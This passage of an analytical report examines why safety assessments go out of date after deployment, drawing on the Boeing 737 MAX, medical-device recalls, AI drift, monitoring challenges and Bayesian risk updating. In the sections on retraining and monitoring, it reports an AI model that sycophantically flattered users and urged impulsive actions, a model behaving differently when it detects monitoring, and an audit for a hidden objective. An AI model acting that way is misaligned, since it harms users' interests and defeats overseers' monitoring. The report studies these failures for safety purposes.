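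Crabtree and colleagues observe that security patches, model updates and usability improvements can each be too minor to need approval but together amount to a substantial modification. They doubt that the existing remedies, including change plans agreed with the regulator in advance, will prevent this. Suppose each of ten software updates to a pump makes nurses 10% more likely to miss an alarm than they were with the previous version, and the manufacturer compares each version only with the one before. A reviewer could reasonably accept each small difference, but after the tenth update nurses miss alarms about 2.6 times as often as they did with the approved pump. Comparing each version with the approved one as well would expose the trend, but someone would have to keep the old measurements.

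Five hours of conversation with five people is not enough to show which of these causes matters most, and the answer probably varies with the product. A maker of networked pumps may have an accurate count of infusions but serious trouble with approval, while a maker of bandages may have little trouble with approval but a poor count of bandages used.

### Grading how far information gets

Companies also differ in how far field information travels before it stops. In 1999 the Dutch reliability engineer Aarnout Brombacher proposed a way of grading them, the Maturity Index on Reliability. He meant it to cover the organisational side of certification under IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems. An assessor follows reliability information through the company and places the company on one of four levels:

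- at level 1, it can count how often its products fail in the field
- at level 2, it can tell where the failures originate, for example in design, in production or in the way customers use the product
- at level 3, it knows the root causes and can correct them
- at level 4, it uses what it has learned to prevent similar failures in later products

A company that has collected recurring complaints but recorded nothing about them in its risk file is at level 1 at best. Without a count of uses, it barely reaches that level. Baxter's first software repair looks like level 3, but the false alarms it produced raise doubts about how well Baxter had understood the problem.

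The index is useful because an assessor can apply it before anyone is hurt and it separates companies that collect data from companies that learn from it. Like FRACAS, however, it deals only with failures. A high grade shows only that information reaches people who understand it, and they may still decide badly or too late. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the manufacturer and the regulator identified the faulty function within about a week, but a second aircraft crashed four months later.

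### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. When a sensor indicated that the angle was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors, so a fault in that sensor could activate it in normal flight.

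According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation board, Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted nose-down movement, counter it immediately and follow a memorised procedure. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. On this basis, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The grade determines how strict the design requirements are. US guidance does not accept a design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, so a more severe classification would have called the reliance on one sensor into question.

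Boeing tested the assumption in a flight simulator by moving the stabiliser the way MCAS would. A faulty sensor also makes the captain's control column shake and sets off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The tests included none of these effects, so the pilots in the simulator didn't have to handle several problems at once, as a crew in the air would.

Boeing also had evidence against the assumption. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's majority staff, is openly hostile to Boeing and the FAA, but it quotes the internal documents at length. It reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, against the four seconds in FAA guidance, and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but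 could find no record of having told the FAA. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful, but its hazard table still described the earlier limits. Information also failed to pass between departments within the FAA. Courthouse News, reporting on a review by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, wrote that the engineers certifying the aircraft did not know of changes to the system that the government's flight-test staff had heard about.

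Trouble first appeared in service on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018. One sensor read about 20 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain eventually switched off the electric trim, the motor that moves the stabiliser, and the crew flew on to their destination using the manual wheel. After landing, he told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude warnings and a pressure light. The NTSB account of what he reported includes neither the nose-down movements nor the switches that had stopped them. On the aircraft's next flight, on 29 October, a different crew encountered the same fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

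The flight recorder soon pointed to the sensor and to MCAS, and on 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive. According to FlightGlobal, the directive required airlines to remind pilots of the recovery procedure but did not mention MCAS, which most pilots had never heard of. By then the FAA had decided that the permanent solution was a design change. This was also when its certification engineers first reviewed MCAS in detail, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

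On 3 December the FAA revised its risk estimate using TARAM, a method that calculates the risk from safety problems in aircraft already in service and helps the agency choose corrective action (National Academies, *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology*, 2022). The FAA estimated that if nobody changed MCAS, more than 15 further fatal crashes would kill over 2,900 people during the fleet's 30-year life. This forecast assumed that the directive was in force and that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly.

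The FAA nevertheless let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, which the agency expected to be ready by July 2019. The House Transportation Committee calls this gambling with the public's safety and translates the forecast into one fatal crash every two years. That is not quite fair to the FAA, because the forecast covered a fleet of 4,800 aircraft and only 387 were in service by March 2019. Over the seven months to July, the forecast rate comes to about 0.3 crashes for the full fleet, but only about one chance in 40 of a crash for 387 aircraft. This is high for an airliner, but an official could conceivably accept it for a few months. The FAA's administrator said the analysis was meant to help determine how quickly to require a fix, and Boeing said its own analysis agreed with the FAA's.

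However, the calculation depends on the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to recover. By late November investigators had described two crews who had met the fault. One recovered and the other did not. Neither had seen the directive, so the FAA was in effect assuming that a reminder of an existing procedure would cut the failure rate from roughly one in two to one in 100. Two flights are far too few to establish a rate, but they were the best field data available, and they did not support the FAA's figure. If one crew in two failed, the expected number of crashes before July would be 50 times as high, or slightly more than one.

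Boeing's fix for MCAS took longer than planned. In late November a Boeing official told pilots at American Airlines that it might take six weeks, but by March Boeing was working towards 12 April. Each delay meant relying on the interim measure for longer, which added to a risk that the FAA had accepted for a limited period. In February, FAA staff drafted a review of how Boeing had shown that MCAS met the rules. Because the review was about compliance, it had no obvious place to record that a system met the rules but was dangerous. The staff found no noncompliance and noted some assumptions that "do not require corrective action".

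On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. This crew had the directive, and the recorder data suggest they switched off the electric trim. But the nose was already so far down that they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. The electric trim appears to have been on again about half a minute before impact, when MCAS made its last nose-down movement. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after regulators elsewhere had done so.

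Of the six feedback steps, reporting failed on the flight before the first crash, when a fuller account to the engineer might have kept the aircraft on the ground. After the crash, observation, reporting and tracing all worked. The FAA also revised its risk estimate, which many of the device companies in Peter's account fail to do, but it kept the kind of assumption about pilots that the crash had just called into question. The decision to change the design was prompt and correct, but the decision about aircraft already in service failed because it left passengers dependent on a reminder to pilots, and the estimate of how well that reminder worked was little more than a guess. Verification came only after the grounding. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022), the work after the crashes identified seven safety issues, and Boeing submitted a new software architecture that used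 both flight control computers at once and was repeatedly tested under failure conditions. The aircraft did not return to service in the US until late 2020, two years after a six-week timeline was discussed.

Later reviews put much of the blame on the method. HSToday reported that the inspector general found the FAA's steps after the accidents consistent with its own risk assessment process. If so, following the process more strictly would not have helped. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* lists among the weaknesses decade-old guidance and a lack of quantifiable data on human factors, which the 1% figure needed. The FAA agreed to all seven of the inspector general's recommendations. Congress ordered an outside evaluation of TARAM, which also called for better risk modelling, according to Inquirer's *Independent review urges updates to FAA risk reports*.

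### Why aviation is still the best counter-example

Aviation as a whole is better at learning from experience than the case of one aircraft might suggest. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022) cites industry statistics showing that US commercial aviation has become more than 40 times safer over several decades. Better engines, navigation and training account for some of this, so the figure does not measure the effect of feedback alone. But few industries have put as much effort into collecting reports of near misses.

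In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, the best-known American incident reporting system, opened in 1976 so that such warnings could reach other airlines.

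Several conditions helped aviation's incident reporting system work. Pilots, controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names. The FAA can punish them, but it agreed to waive penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. Pilots also have a strong personal motive to report hazards, since they are on board when an aircraft crashes. By contrast, a nurse who reports a silenced alarm may be reporting herself to her employer, and the danger was to a patient rather than to her.

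The aviation industry around the system provided other advantages. Airlines and regulators count flights and flying hours, so they can calculate incident rates. Few companies make large airliners, and the FAA can order a change to every affected aircraft on the US register. A medical device regulator, by contrast, deals with thousands of companies and with hospitals that may not know which of their pumps have the latest software.

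A hospital system could copy the confidentiality and the waiver fairly easily. Counting uses would be harder, and no regulator can supply the personal motive. Even with every condition in place, NASA can only analyse the reports and send out alerts. The FAA, the airlines and the manufacturers decide whether to change an aircraft or a procedure. The FAA and Boeing had the information they needed about the 737 MAX by November 2018, but they failed to respond to it adequately.

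## Why assessments of AI systems go out of date

Boeing's assumption about pilots was already wrong when the 737 MAX entered service. The second premise also covers assumptions that are true at release and later become false, and these matter more for AI. The software, its inputs and its users can all change while the risk assessment stays the same.

### Five kinds of change

Practical drift is the gradual departure of a system's operation from what its approved safety assessment assumed. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, illustrate it with an aircraft that steers itself along a runway's centreline using a camera and a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples). The safety case, the documented argument that the system is acceptably safe, limits how far the aircraft may stray from the line and specifies when the camera system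 must disengage. An operator who wants aircraft to clear the runway sooner might accept a larger deviation on a wide, dry runway in clear weather. If nothing goes wrong, the operator might also delay the disengagement. Denney and Pai compare this to keeping up with traffic when everyone is driving above the speed limit. The controls no longer work as the safety case describes, even though nobody is trying to subvert safety, and the change looks more harmless the longer operations continue without incident.

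The operating environment changes when a system is used in a different setting from the one its developer tested. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a triage tool that is tested on general hospital patients and then used to manage the queue for intensive care. The same readings may point to a different outcome there, which engineers call concept drift. Even if the readings mean the same thing, the risk can change because the patients are more ill than those in the test. Suppose the tool misses one in ten patients who need urgent treatment. If 2% of patients need it, the tool misses one in every 500 patients it assesses. If 20% need it, the tool misses one in every 50, even though its error rate is the same.

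Data drift is a change in the inputs a system receives. Babic and colleagues imagine a glucose monitor that was trained on data from obese younger men and is now used by older men who are not obese. Diabetes could be equally common in both groups, but the model has seen few people like its new users, so its training data don't represent them. Moving a system to a new hospital can easily cause both data drift and concept drift. Engineers can detect data drift from the inputs alone, but to detect concept drift they need to know the right answers. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, that these answers are often unavailable while a system is running. Engineers therefore watch for shifts in inputs and predictions instead, which can produce false alarms about harmless shifts and miss cases where the inputs look normal but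 their relationship to the right answers has changed.

A system's use changes when people give it a new task or when new kinds of people start using it. Suppose a bank assesses a chatbot for questions about card payments, and customers in debt then begin asking it whether to stop paying their rent. The model is the same, but the bank's assumptions about who would ask, and how a wrong answer would affect them, no longer hold. Other companies can also extend a model's capabilities. Ziosi and colleagues point out that tests before release may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than it will have later. An assessment that found a model incapable of some harmful task may therefore be out of date once somebody connects it to better tools.

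The last kind is a silent change by a supplier, where the company that provides the model, or the software around it, updates its product and customers have no record of the change. On 26 March 2026 the AI developer Anthropic changed Claude Code, its programming assistant, to discard the model's older reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept discarding it at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive", according to Anthropic's account as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The models themselves were not at fault, so a customer who had tested a particular model and noted its version number would have seen the same number even though the product had become worse. Such a change breaks the assumption that the product in use is still the one the customer assessed.

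Willison (2025) noted that the GPT-4o model in OpenAI's ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, cites a study that measured changes in the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, when OpenAI gave users no information about updates. Iyer argues that conventional change management depends on changes arriving as separate events that somebody can record. This is a problem for a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which requires a new assessment when significant changes occur, because an organisation can comply only if it notices them.

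### Why causes are hard to find

An engineer who suspects that a pump fails to detect a blocked line can check by clamping the tubing. Faults in a generative AI model, which produces text or images, can be harder to reproduce because the same input can give different outputs. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 200 replies to a certain question. An investigator who asks the question 20 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing the fault, and would need to ask it about 600 times for a 95% chance. For the same reason, 20 good answers after a repair are very weak evidence that the fault has gone.

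Variation in user feedback also makes faults harder to detect. In early August 2025 users began to report worse responses from Claude, but according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, these reports were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. Anthropic began investigating only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate infrastructure bugs. Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), first reports the root causes as identified on 12 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with Claude Code in 2026, when three unrelated changes each affected a different share of users on a different schedule, so people reported very different symptoms.

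Even someone who can reproduce a bad output may be unable to explain it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can specify in advance how a system might fail. That works for a pump, whose parts have known functions, but a large language model's decision logic is opaque. Its failures can also be hard to recognise, because a wrong answer may be as fluent as a right one. An investigator may have the full text of a harmful conversation and still not know which hazard log entry it belongs under, or whether any existing control should have prevented it.

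Sometimes a single event cannot show whether anything failed. Babic and colleagues describe a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still have worked properly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same estimate for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its predictions are clearly wrong. A reporting system that takes in one patient at a time will not collect the evidence needed to show this.

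The records that an investigator needs are usually split between organizations. Suppose a hospital buys a note-taking program from an integrator, a company that builds products on another company's model, and the program leaves a drug allergy out of a patient's notes. The model's developer knows when it last changed the model. The integrator knows what instructions and documents its program gave the model. Only the hospital knows that the patient had an allergic reaction, and each of the three could check its own records and find nothing wrong.

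The parties may also disagree about who should act. Iyer writes that a single harmful action could come from the model, the author of its instructions, the owner of a connected tool or the manager who approved the system. Her ratings of how well teams handle such failures are based on constructed scenarios and do not measure what real teams do. She also cites documented cases, including one in which Air Canada argued that its website chatbot, which had invented a refund policy, was "a separate legal entity". A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable in 2024.

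### Repairs that change other behaviour

A programmer who corrects one line of ordinary software can usually list the functions that depend on it and test those. A trained model has no such line, because its behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights, many of which affect several kinds of answer. Retraining adjusts these weights to improve results on new examples, and it preserves other behaviour only to the extent that the training also includes examples of it. Iyer adds that a new model version can change responses to every input, and that no line-by-line comparison shows where the changes are.

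One example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI intended as an improvement, not a repair. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the version released on 25 April 2025 was more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update* explains that the company had combined several training changes, which together weakened the main signal guiding the model's behaviour. Automated evaluations and a limited user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave their concerns too little weight.

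One of the combined changes was a new training signal based on user feedback. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI had given too much influence to immediate "thumbs up" ratings. These ratings were field data that went straight into the design, but they measured whether people liked an answer, which is poor evidence of whether it was good for them. Using more data from deployment does not by itself make a product safer if nobody asks which hazard the data are relevant to.

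Updates to conventional software can also introduce new faults, as Baxter's second pump software did, but a manufacturer has more to recheck after retraining an AI model. Any control that relies on the model's behaviour could have become weaker, including controls unrelated to the original complaint. If a hazard log has 200 such controls and each needs 600 test runs, rechecking them all takes 120,000 runs. That may be practical where another program can judge the answers, but it is far less practical for the kind of fault that the expert testers noticed in GPT-4o, which a person has to judge from the whole conversation.

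### What people who monitor AI systems report

In March 2026 NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) as report AI 800-4. It draws on three workshops, held in April and May 2025, and a review of 87 papers. About 200 outside experts took part, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers. This produced six categories of monitoring, and the table gives one difficulty from each.

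| Category | What it measures | A reported difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers for comparison arrive late or never |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Usage records do not show what users intended |
| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
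| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Many organisations do not track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people and society | Incident logs can miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

Some barriers affect all six categories. Monitoring methods lack generally trusted standards, and models change faster than the arrangements for monitoring them. Monitoring also costs money and needs scarce experts. Companies have little incentive to report incidents, and competition pushes them to release products quickly.

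Poor visibility is the most important barrier to tracing an event. Rao and colleagues cite work showing that a model's developer does not know how people use it unless the companies deploying it monitor that use and pass on what they learn. Privacy law or promises to business customers may prevent those companies from sharing the logs. In one exercise that the report cites, several teams tried to discover a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without it failed. A hospital or an independent investigator will usually lack that access too.

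The report collects opinions and does not measure how often each problem occurs. Academic researchers were also the largest group at the biggest workshop, and they may see different problems from the engineers who run these systems. Still, participants considered it an open question what the plan is when monitoring finds an anomaly. Another open question was, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" For a medical device, ISO 14971 at least makes the manufacturer responsible. If experts on AI monitoring cannot say who has that responsibility for an AI system, better measurements may not lead to better designs.

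Ziosi and colleagues describe a related problem in the data on the most capable general-purpose models. They distinguish three kinds of post-deployment data:

- integration and usage data, which show where companies deploy a model, in which sectors and for what kinds of application
- application data, which show how people use a particular product and include activity logs, user feedback and reports of flaws
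- impact and incident data, which record actual harms and wider social or economic effects

Revising a risk estimate requires three kinds of data. Incident data give the number of harms, application data help to explain how they happened, and integration and usage data show how much the system was used and in what settings. For example, ten reports of dangerous medical advice from a chatbot do not give a rate without the number of uses. The developer also cannot choose a control without seeing what led to the advice.

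Each kind of data has gaps. Information on integration often comes from surveys and voluntary reports, and companies keep application logs in inconsistent forms. Public incident databases also rely on voluntary reports, which tend to cover events that attract attention more than the most probable or severe ones. Ziosi and colleagues do not measure how often developers privately link these data to their risk analysis, but it seems likely that few do it well, because the data are spread over so many organisations.

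### The record of AI-enabled medical devices

The FDA publishes adverse-event reports and recalls for medical devices, which allows a partial check on these opinions. Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI-enabled devices to 943 adverse-event reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the reports. Their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting, so the counts do not show that these products are the most dangerous.

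The reports often lack the details that an investigator would need to recognise a change in environment or use. None of the 943 reports gives the location of the event, 32% omit the date, and 73% do not record whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. The event categories can also be misleading. The FDA's database lists two of the events as deaths, but neither report's text links the death to the device. In another case, a manufacturer reported an injury from its device after a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment, but then found that a human analyst had made the mistake. The database has no category for data drift or concept drift because a gradual loss of accuracy is not an "adverse event", so a manufacturer could have a serious drift problem without any reports against its device.

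Recalls show which problems led someone to act. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recall events affecting 60 of 950 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the share for all devices that reach the market by the same route.

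This timing suggests that many of the assumptions were false from the start. Lee and colleagues' estimates, which account for devices that had been on the market only a short time, also suggest this. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall within a year, another 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two years after that. If gradual change were the main cause, we would expect recalls to become more common as devices aged. However, recalls miss undetected problems, and the study left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. The recall record therefore supports premise 2's claim that some assumptions are false at release better than its claim that others stop holding later, but the record is too incomplete to settle the question of drift.

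Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 43 recalled devices among 903, with a median of 458 days from authorisation to recall. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study, compared with 2.6% of those with one. Better testing before release might therefore have caught some of the faults, although the two groups may differ in other ways. Usage problems were the most common type recorded, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled devices. Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems may arise when a device is used in a setting unlike the one its developer planned for. That would be evidence of change in environment or use, but the category also covers simple mistakes. One user of the glucose monitor that Babic and colleagues discuss had tested himself with expired strips.

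A third study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 40 of 691 devices had been recalled. Software problems caused 85 of the 113 recalls, and some of these problems led to lost scans or to scans going to several patients. Only 14 of the 40 devices had any adverse event on record, so an outsider who relied on adverse-event reports alone would have missed most of the devices that were later recalled. Manufacturers must have learned of many faults in other ways, perhaps from their own tests or from complaints that never became official reports.

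### When fast correction is a real advantage

Software has advantages over a mechanical product. It can log every input and output, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once, whereas Baxter's hospitals waited three and a half years for cleared software. OpenAI began withdrawing the faulty GPT-4o update on 28 April 2025, three days after releasing it. By the next day it had restored the earlier version for all free users and expected to finish with paying users within hours. Anthropic reports, in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, that a change to its serving software made some of one model's responses worse for 56.5 hours in August 2025, after which the company reversed it.

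The advantage is real when the developer controls every running copy, has an earlier version that it knows to be better, and finds out about the problem quickly. The last condition is often the hardest to meet. Restoring an old version may take hours, but Anthropic needed weeks to find the causes of the complaints in 2025. The following year, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had fixed the last of the three problems by 20 April, 25 days after it introduced the session bug. Logs help only if they contain the relevant facts. A chatbot's log, like the pump's record of a silenced alarm, is incomplete. It shows what the user typed and what the model replied, but not what the user did next.

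Developers also often lack control over every copy of their systems. Some publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it, and a participant in NIST's workshops described such models as "impossible to retract". An integrator that rents a model may be unable to restore the old version if the supplier has withdrawn it. Medical device manufacturers may need a regulator's clearance before they change anything. Of the recalls that Lee and colleagues counted, 59% were still open when their study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. An open recall does not prove that the fault remains, but these figures suggest that software problems are not always resolved quickly.

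Correcting a system does not undo what people have already done with its output. Australia's Robodebt scheme treated averages of people's income as their actual income and raised about 1.76 billion dollars in unlawful debts. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not a learned model, but an AI system that feeds estimates into automatic decisions could do the same. Changing the formula would have prevented new errors, but it would not have returned money to people who had already paid.

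Reverting to an earlier version works best against a supplier's faulty update, because the old version didn't have the fault. It does little about the other kinds of change. If an operator has relaxed the limits on a taxiing aircraft, someone has to restore them. If a hospital now uses a triage tool in intensive care, the tool's earlier versions were trained on data from the same general patients as the current one, so the hospital has to retrain the tool, restrict its use or stop using it.

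## Revising a risk estimate with field data

When an operator's habits, the patients or the users have changed, the team has to estimate how much the risk has grown before it can choose a sensible remedy. The old estimate may rest on years of analysis and the new evidence on a few incidents, so neither should simply replace the other. Bayesian updating combines them by starting from what the team believed before release and moving that belief further as more evidence comes in.

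### The arithmetic of updating

A demand is an occasion that calls for a control to act, and the control's success rate is the share of demands on which it works. Nobody knows the true rate, so the team describes its belief as a probability distribution over possible rates. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), in which *a* and *b* act like the numbers of successes and failures in earlier trials. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and it narrows as *a* + *b* grows. If the team's starting belief, or prior, is Beta(*a*, *b*) and the control then succeeds *s* times and fails *f* times in use, the revised belief, or posterior, is Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *f*).

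The update is plain addition because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior plausibility of each possible rate *p* by the probability of the new data if *p* were the true rate. A beta prior is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1), and the probability of the data is proportional to *p*^*s* × (1 − *p*)^*f*. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, which gives another beta distribution.

The infusion pump's manufacturer assumed that nurses would deal with 99 of every 100 alarms. If the team gives this assumption the weight of 100 observed alarms, its prior is Beta(99, 1). In a later study on the wards, nurses deal with 90 of 100 alarms. The posterior is Beta(189, 11), and the estimated share of unattended alarms rises from 1% to 5.5%. If the team had given the assumption the weight of only ten alarms, the estimate would have risen to 9.2%. A manufacturer can choose a prior so heavy that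 no realistic amount of field data will noticeably change the estimate, so the weight needs as much justification as the mean.

### The taxiing aircraft

Denney and Pai apply this method to the aircraft that steers itself along a runway, using invented but plausible numbers. The harm is the aircraft running off the side of the runway. In the scenario they analyse, it taxis slowly at dusk on a wet runway in poor visibility, and the camera may not pick up the centreline markings. One control should then disengage the neural network that estimates the aircraft's position. If the aircraft still strays too far, emergency braking should stop it.

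In 32 flight tests before deployment, the disengagement control worked 24 times and failed eight, so its prior is Beta(24, 8). The operator then lets the network stay engaged for longer than the safety case allows. The control fails in four of the next ten operations under these conditions. Denney and Pai keep counting failures against the original requirement even though the operator has relaxed it. This is sensible, because otherwise relaxing the requirement would improve the control's record. They also update the chance of obscured markings and feed both updated estimates into a model that links causes, controls and outcomes.

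| Quantity | Before deployment | After ten operations |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement control works | Beta(24, 8), mean 0.750 | Beta(30, 12), mean 0.714 |
| Markings are obscured | Beta(10, 190), mean 0.050 | Beta(14, 196), mean 0.067 |
| Aircraft leaves the runway | 1.60 in 100,000 operations | 2.39 in 100,000 operations |

Dividing the new estimate of the harm by the old one gives a risk ratio of 1.49, so the estimated risk has grown by about half. An operator that recalculates the ratio regularly can fit a line through the results, and the slope shows how fast the system is drifting.

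The official risk category, however, stays the same, because each category covers a range of probabilities. Denney and Pai note that this would suggest the change may be acceptably safe. A reviewer who looked only at the category would have had no reason to object to this first relaxation, but the four failures breach the control's own indicator, a limit of two failures in ten operations. The operator then tolerates larger deviations from the centreline, so emergency braking starts later. The estimate rises to about 2.4 in 10,000, fifteen times the original figure and above the approved target, possibly without any aircraft leaving the runway.

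Ten operations are weak evidence, though. A control that still worked 75% of the time would fail at least four times in ten about 22% of the time by chance. It would breach the two-failure limit 47% of the time, because the limit requires a success rate of roughly 83%, higher than the control achieved in its tests. More data would not solve this, because over 100 operations an equivalent limit of 20 failures would trigger an alert about 85% of the time even if nothing had changed. The breach is a good reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence that the relaxation caused it. The prototype software also passes only the means through the risk model, so the figure of 2.39 has no margin of error, though Denney and Pai plan to add one.

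A ratio to the baseline also does not show whether the baseline was acceptable. The paper's illustrative target for this scenario works out to one runway departure in 100,000 operations, and the original estimate of 1.60 already exceeds it. After the first relaxation, the ratio to the target would be 2.39.

### Counting the demands

The example does not count demands on the control consistently. Denney and Pai subtract the control's four failures from the ten operations to get six successes. But in this scenario the control is needed only when the markings are obscured, so six successes and four failures imply that the markings were obscured in all ten operations. Yet they count only four occurrences of obscured markings, reasoning that the markings must have been obscured each time the control failed.

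Either of two assumptions would make the counts agree. If the markings were obscured in all ten operations, the posterior for obscured markings is Beta(20, 190), with a mean of 0.095, and working back from the published figures gives a risk ratio of roughly 2.1. If they were obscured in only four, the control failed every time it was needed, its posterior is Beta(24, 12), and the ratio is roughly 1.7. Both ratios exceed 1.49 because the published version counts six successes for the control in operations where, by its other count, the control was not needed.

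This sort of mistake matters more when demands are rare. If markings are obscured in 50 of 1,000 operations and the control fails in 25 of those 50, it fails on half of its demands, but dividing by all operations gives a failure rate of 2.5%. A pump manufacturer would make the same mistake if it counted infusions without an alarm as successes for the nurses, since those infusions provide no evidence of how nurses respond to alarms.

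Even a success can be hard to recognise. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. If the monitor makes the car brake and nothing bad happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. To find out, an analyst has to simulate what would have happened without the braking, so the answer depends on the quality of the simulation.

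### Precedents in nuclear power and the process industries

For decades, nuclear plant operators have revised their risk estimates while plants are in service. In a probabilistic safety assessment, analysts model the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and calculate the likelihood of each. The method works because analysts can divide a plant into parts whose failure rates they know or can model, then combine those rates mathematically, as Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. In a living probabilistic safety assessment, staff keep the model consistent with the plant's current condition and operation. They update it when they replace a valve, for example, or when a pump starts failing more often.

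According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Living probabilistic safety assessment (LPSA)* (1999), many plants had already carried out assessments to find their main vulnerabilities and wanted to use them to run more safely and efficiently. An outdated model would be a poor guide for that. At the Koeberg plant in South Africa, updating is routine and has a written procedure, Eskom's *PSA Updating and Maintenance* (2024). It applies to everyone who collects, evaluates or validates information for an update, and it covers the software and documentation as well as the models.

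Routine updating does not guarantee that the model is right. The Borssele plant in the Netherlands has had a living assessment since 1995, but nearly two decades later it changed its model after an IAEA review mission (Roose, Schoonakker and colleagues, 2014, *A Plant's Perspective on a Full Scope PSA Update*).

Dynamic risk assessment, which chemical engineers developed for process plants, uses near misses more directly. The analyst starts with an upset, such as a tank that begins to overfill, and lists the controls that should keep it from becoming a spill. Each upset provides evidence about every control it reaches. If the level alarm fails but the shut-off valve closes, the analyst records a failure for the alarm and a success for the valve.

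Suppose a plant starts with Beta(19, 1) for the alarm and Beta(49, 1) for the valve, giving failure rates of 5% and 2%. If the two fail independently, one overfill in 1,000 should end in a spill. Over a year, the tank begins to overfill 20 times. The alarm fails four times and the valve closes all four times, so nothing spills. The posteriors are Beta(35, 5) for the alarm and Beta(53, 1) for the valve, and the estimated chance of a spill has still more than doubled, to about one in 430 overfills.

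Both methods need parts with known functions, which a neural network lacks. For AI systems, Wisakanto and colleagues propose estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and recording the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. Broad bands suit weak data, but they have the same drawback as the aircraft's risk category, since a risk that grows by half will usually stay in its band.

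### CENTRY, a model for AI systems

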